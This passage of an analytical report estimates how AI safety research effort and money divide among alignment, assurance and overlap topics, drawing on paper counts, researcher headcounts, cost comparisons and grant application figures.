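*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) gives the topics that ETO's count lacks. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups papers by which others they cite. They searched it for safety keywords, found 42 candidate groups, and screened these by hand, leaving eight groups with 15,197 papers in total. The eight cover robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to work out what people want from their feedback or behaviour).

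Toner and Acharya also read a random sample from each group to estimate the share of its papers that were relevant. Multiplying by those shares leaves about 5,640 papers on robustness, 4,200 on interpretability and 2,900 on reward learning. The brief gives two different shares for some of the reward learning papers, and using the lower ones would reduce that total to about 2,550. Here, robustness counts as assurance, interpretability as overlap and reward learning as alignment.

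Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did a smaller count by hand in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, ten about robustness and nine about evaluations. The other 11 covered topics such as honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. An earlier version missed some papers because of a coding error.

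| What is counted | Alignment | Assurance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All money, 2020–25 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Public money | 3% | 52% | 45% |
| Philanthropic money | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| Papers, Toner and Acharya | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| Company papers, Delaney and colleagues | 47.5% | 15% | 37.5% |

The money rows use the fractional rule. Papers on assurance outnumber papers on alignment by about two to one, close to the 2.3 to one for dollars, but the two ratios measure somewhat different things. Much of the reward learning research is about robots that learn from demonstrations, and Toner and Acharya think a lot of it aims to make robots more responsive to individual users. They call the topic an awkward fit with AI safety. If half of those papers moved to the overlap category, alignment's share would fall to 11%. The papers also predate most of the money, since the map dates from 2021.

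The company papers look much more like philanthropic research than public research, but companies have their own reasons for doing this work. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would pay for it anyway. The estimate includes none of that spending.

Strauss and colleagues counted 795 university papers and 383 company papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI. After they divided credit among authors' employers, safety made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. This count can't be used to check the assurance total, because the search terms were phrases such as "language model" and "transformer", which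 would rarely appear in a paper proving that a drone's controller is safe.

### Who paid for the papers

None of these studies sorted papers by funder, though funding acknowledgements would make that possible. Strauss and colleagues thank the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, none of which has a row in the philanthropic series. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving. Both papers study the field rather than doing alignment or robustness research, but they show how a sample of acknowledgements could reveal funders that a search of grant databases misses.

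A sample of 100 alignment papers and 100 robustness papers would be enough to distinguish a field where philanthropy supports 60% of papers from one where it supports 20%, because each percentage would have a margin of error of at most ten points either way. Credit for each paper should be split equally among the funders it names, since a laboratory may list every grant it holds.

The result would still miss research that never becomes a paper. Juric and colleagues note that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appears only as preprints or blog posts, and that MIRI chose not to publish most of its work, for security reasons. A count of papers would therefore include almost none of the work funded by Open Philanthropy's largest technical grant of 2020, which went to MIRI.

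### Researchers by topic

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, lists 67 active organisations with 604 full-time technical researchers, up from an estimate of about 300 in 2022. Another 500 people work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The author looked at each organisation's team page, its LinkedIn profiles and its output, then made what the post's comments call an intuitive guess. Adding up the list by topic and applying the same categories as for the money gives:

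| Topic | Researchers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 190 | Unsorted |
| Interpretability | 122 | Overlap |
| Evaluations | 100 | Overlap |
| Safety of language models | 82 | Alignment |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | Alignment |
| Theory, value learning and multi-agent alignment | 27 | Alignment |
| AI security | 21 | Assurance |
| Control, monitoring and provable safety | 16 | Overlap |
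| Forecasting and other | 17 | Unsorted |

Of the 397 researchers whose topic fits a category, 35% work on alignment, 5% on assurance and 60% on overlap topics. The philanthropic money splits 36%, 6% and 58%. The evidence doesn't support so close a match, because the list includes people whom philanthropy doesn't pay. Removing staff at the British institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta changes the researchers' split to 41%, 7% and 52%. In 2025 alone, the philanthropic money split 27%, 5% and 68%. In all four splits, though, overlap is the largest category, alignment is second and assurance is a distant third.

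The small number for assurance is a poor measure of how many people do it, because the list covers organisations that the AI safety community recognises as its own. ETO's latest figures imply about 56,000 articles over six years, or more than 9,000 a year. If only the 604 people on the list had written them, each would have produced about 15 a year. Most of the authors must work elsewhere, largely in universities.

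The list is probably too short even for the community it covers. One commenter noted that the author's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. Another said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30. The list also includes only about half of the AI Security Institute's technical staff, though many of the others work on weapons or cyberattacks.

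Company teams are the hardest to count. Arb Research puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. At a company with 3,000 employees, 3% would be 90 people, more than are listed for any company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that companies are taking over safety research from universities, which would make any undercount of company staff matter more each year.

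### How much academia contributes

The forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* challenges the idea that hardly anyone works on AI safety. It cites claims by 80,000 Hours that the world spent less than $50 million a year on the field and that fewer than 100 people worked on it. The post counts academics in neighbouring areas at a discount and concludes that they contribute at least as much as effective altruists do, to within an order of magnitude. Its author has high confidence that the contribution is notable but low confidence in the specific estimates.

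If an average article takes half a year of one person's time, the 9,300 articles a year in ETO's count represent about 4,700 years of work. Academia would then match the 604 listed researchers if 13% of that work is relevant to alignment. Someone who expects robustness research to carry over to very capable systems would put the share well above 13%, while someone who counts only work motivated by the danger of misalignment would put it well below.

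The calculation is crude (some articles come from companies or from the listed organisations themselves), but it shows why estimates of academia's contribution vary so much. The number of articles is known to within perhaps a factor of two, but the discount could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, which alone changes academia's contribution from about 2,300 researcher-years to 47.

### What a dollar buys

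Spending would not be proportional to the number of papers even if both counts were perfect, because a dollar buys different amounts of research in different places. The doctoral student figures below are assumptions about a large American university. The non-profit figure comes from FAR.AI's expansion grant, which pays about $9.6 million a year for an estimated 25 people.

| | Doctoral student | Non-profit researcher |
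|---|---|---|
| Stipend and benefits | $50,000 | |
| University overheads at 55% | $27,500 | |
| Tuition | $20,000 | |
| Total per year | $97,500 | $382,000 |
| Years of work per $1 million | 10.3 | 2.6 |

A million dollars therefore buys about four times as many years of work in a doctoral programme. Courses and teaching may take half of a student's time, which would halve the advantage. Students are also less experienced, and they usually have less computing power, which is one reason the Alignment Project offers it as well as grants.

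The non-profit figure looks plausible when compared with the totals. The headcount includes 463 researchers outside the four big AI companies, ARIA and the British institute. The $145 million in philanthropic research funding for 2025 comes to about $312,000 per researcher, or $156,000 to $208,000 if the true number of researchers is 50% to 100% higher. The British institute's £66 million budget for 2025–26 comes to about $870,000 for each of 100 technical staff, but it covers much besides their salaries.

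These prices affect the comparison between the two kinds of research. The estimate has $384 million for assurance and $166 million for alignment, a ratio of 2.3 to one. If all the assurance money went to doctoral students and all the alignment money went to non-profit researchers, it would fund about 3,900 years of assurance work and 430 years of alignment work, a ratio of nine to one. Real budgets are more mixed. Berkeley's alignment group trains students and SRI pays professional engineers for assurance, so the true ratio of years of work probably lies between these two.

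The cost of a researcher is also rising. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and for higher salaries to compete for talent. If a laboratory's grant doubles and its cost per researcher rises by 50%, its staff grows by only a third. Dollar totals will therefore overstate how fast the research is growing.

### Applications and awards

The Alignment Project's first round is often said to have drawn about 800 applications, though UK AISI's programme page lists only the awards. With 60 awards, the success rate would be about 7.5%. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. If the rejected applicants asked for similar amounts, applicants requested about £360 million in total, 13 times the available funding.

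Some of the 740 rejected proposals, which requested £333 million in total, were presumably weak or off topic, and some applicants may have found money elsewhere. But even if only a quarter deserved support, funding them would have taken about £83 million, three times the size of the round. A shortage of applicants is therefore a poor explanation for why this programme wasn't larger.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, says instead that staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact, and that it will keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. It has tried to save staff time by requiring active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so the organisations it funds are short of people too.

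A shortage of staff can shape a funder's spending regardless of its research priorities. Suppose investigating any grant takes 40 hours. Giving away $1 billion in a year would take about 28 full-time people if grants were the size of the funder's average technical grant in 2025, somewhat under $800,000. At $20 million a grant, it would take about one person. Large grants take longer to investigate, but not 25 times longer. A funder in a hurry will therefore favour organisations that can absorb a lot of money, even if it thinks small university projects are equally valuable.

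### Does spending reveal priorities?

There is a good case for judging funders by their budgets, because a strategy document can endorse every worthy aim, but a dollar spent on one project can't be spent on another. The American pattern also persisted under presidents of both parties, with no named federal programme making misalignment its main target. Strauss and colleagues reason similarly about companies, treating the topics of companies' papers as evidence that business incentives shape their research.

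But many public funders have limited freedom to choose what they fund. DARPA has to start from a military need, and ministers gave the British institute a remit that emphasises weapons and crime. Laws on other subjects also affect what gets studied. The European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability papers, and Toner and Acharya suggest that its data protection law may be one reason. The law addresses users' right to an explanation of how their data has been processed, which gave researchers a reason to study explanations whether or not EU policymakers were worried about deceptive AI.

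Donors who look for neglected work are harder to account for. Delaney and colleagues argue that other funders may waste money if they ignore what companies will do anyway. They expected slow progress without outside support on models built to misbehave for study, safety between interacting AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. They also found no company papers on controlling untrusted AI, the subject in which Redwood specialises. The $70 million grant to Redwood may therefore reflect how little others were doing on control as much as how important the funder thinks it is.

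The estimate's own figures show how strong this effect could be. Governments spent $361 million on assurance alone and $19 million on alignment alone, and philanthropy spent a total of $170 million on the two. A donor with that $170 million who thought the two equally important, and wanted total spending on them to be equal, would give all of it to alignment, which would still have only $189 million. Philanthropy actually gave $147 million to alignment and $23 million to assurance. That split is less lopsided than the one this donor would choose, so it is not evidence that donors value alignment more.

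Likewise, a government that sees foundations paying for alignment research may spend its own money elsewhere, even if it considers alignment important.

Success rates by topic would separate a funder's preferences from those of its applicants. Suppose a programme receives 40 alignment proposals and 400 assurance proposals. If it funds four alignment proposals and 40 assurance proposals, both fields have a 10% success rate, and the mix of awards follows the mix of proposals. If it funds one alignment proposal and 43 assurance proposals, the reviewers either preferred assurance or received much weaker alignment proposals. Publishing the reviewers' scores would help distinguish these explanations. NSF and UK AISI could release these numbers without naming rejected applicants.
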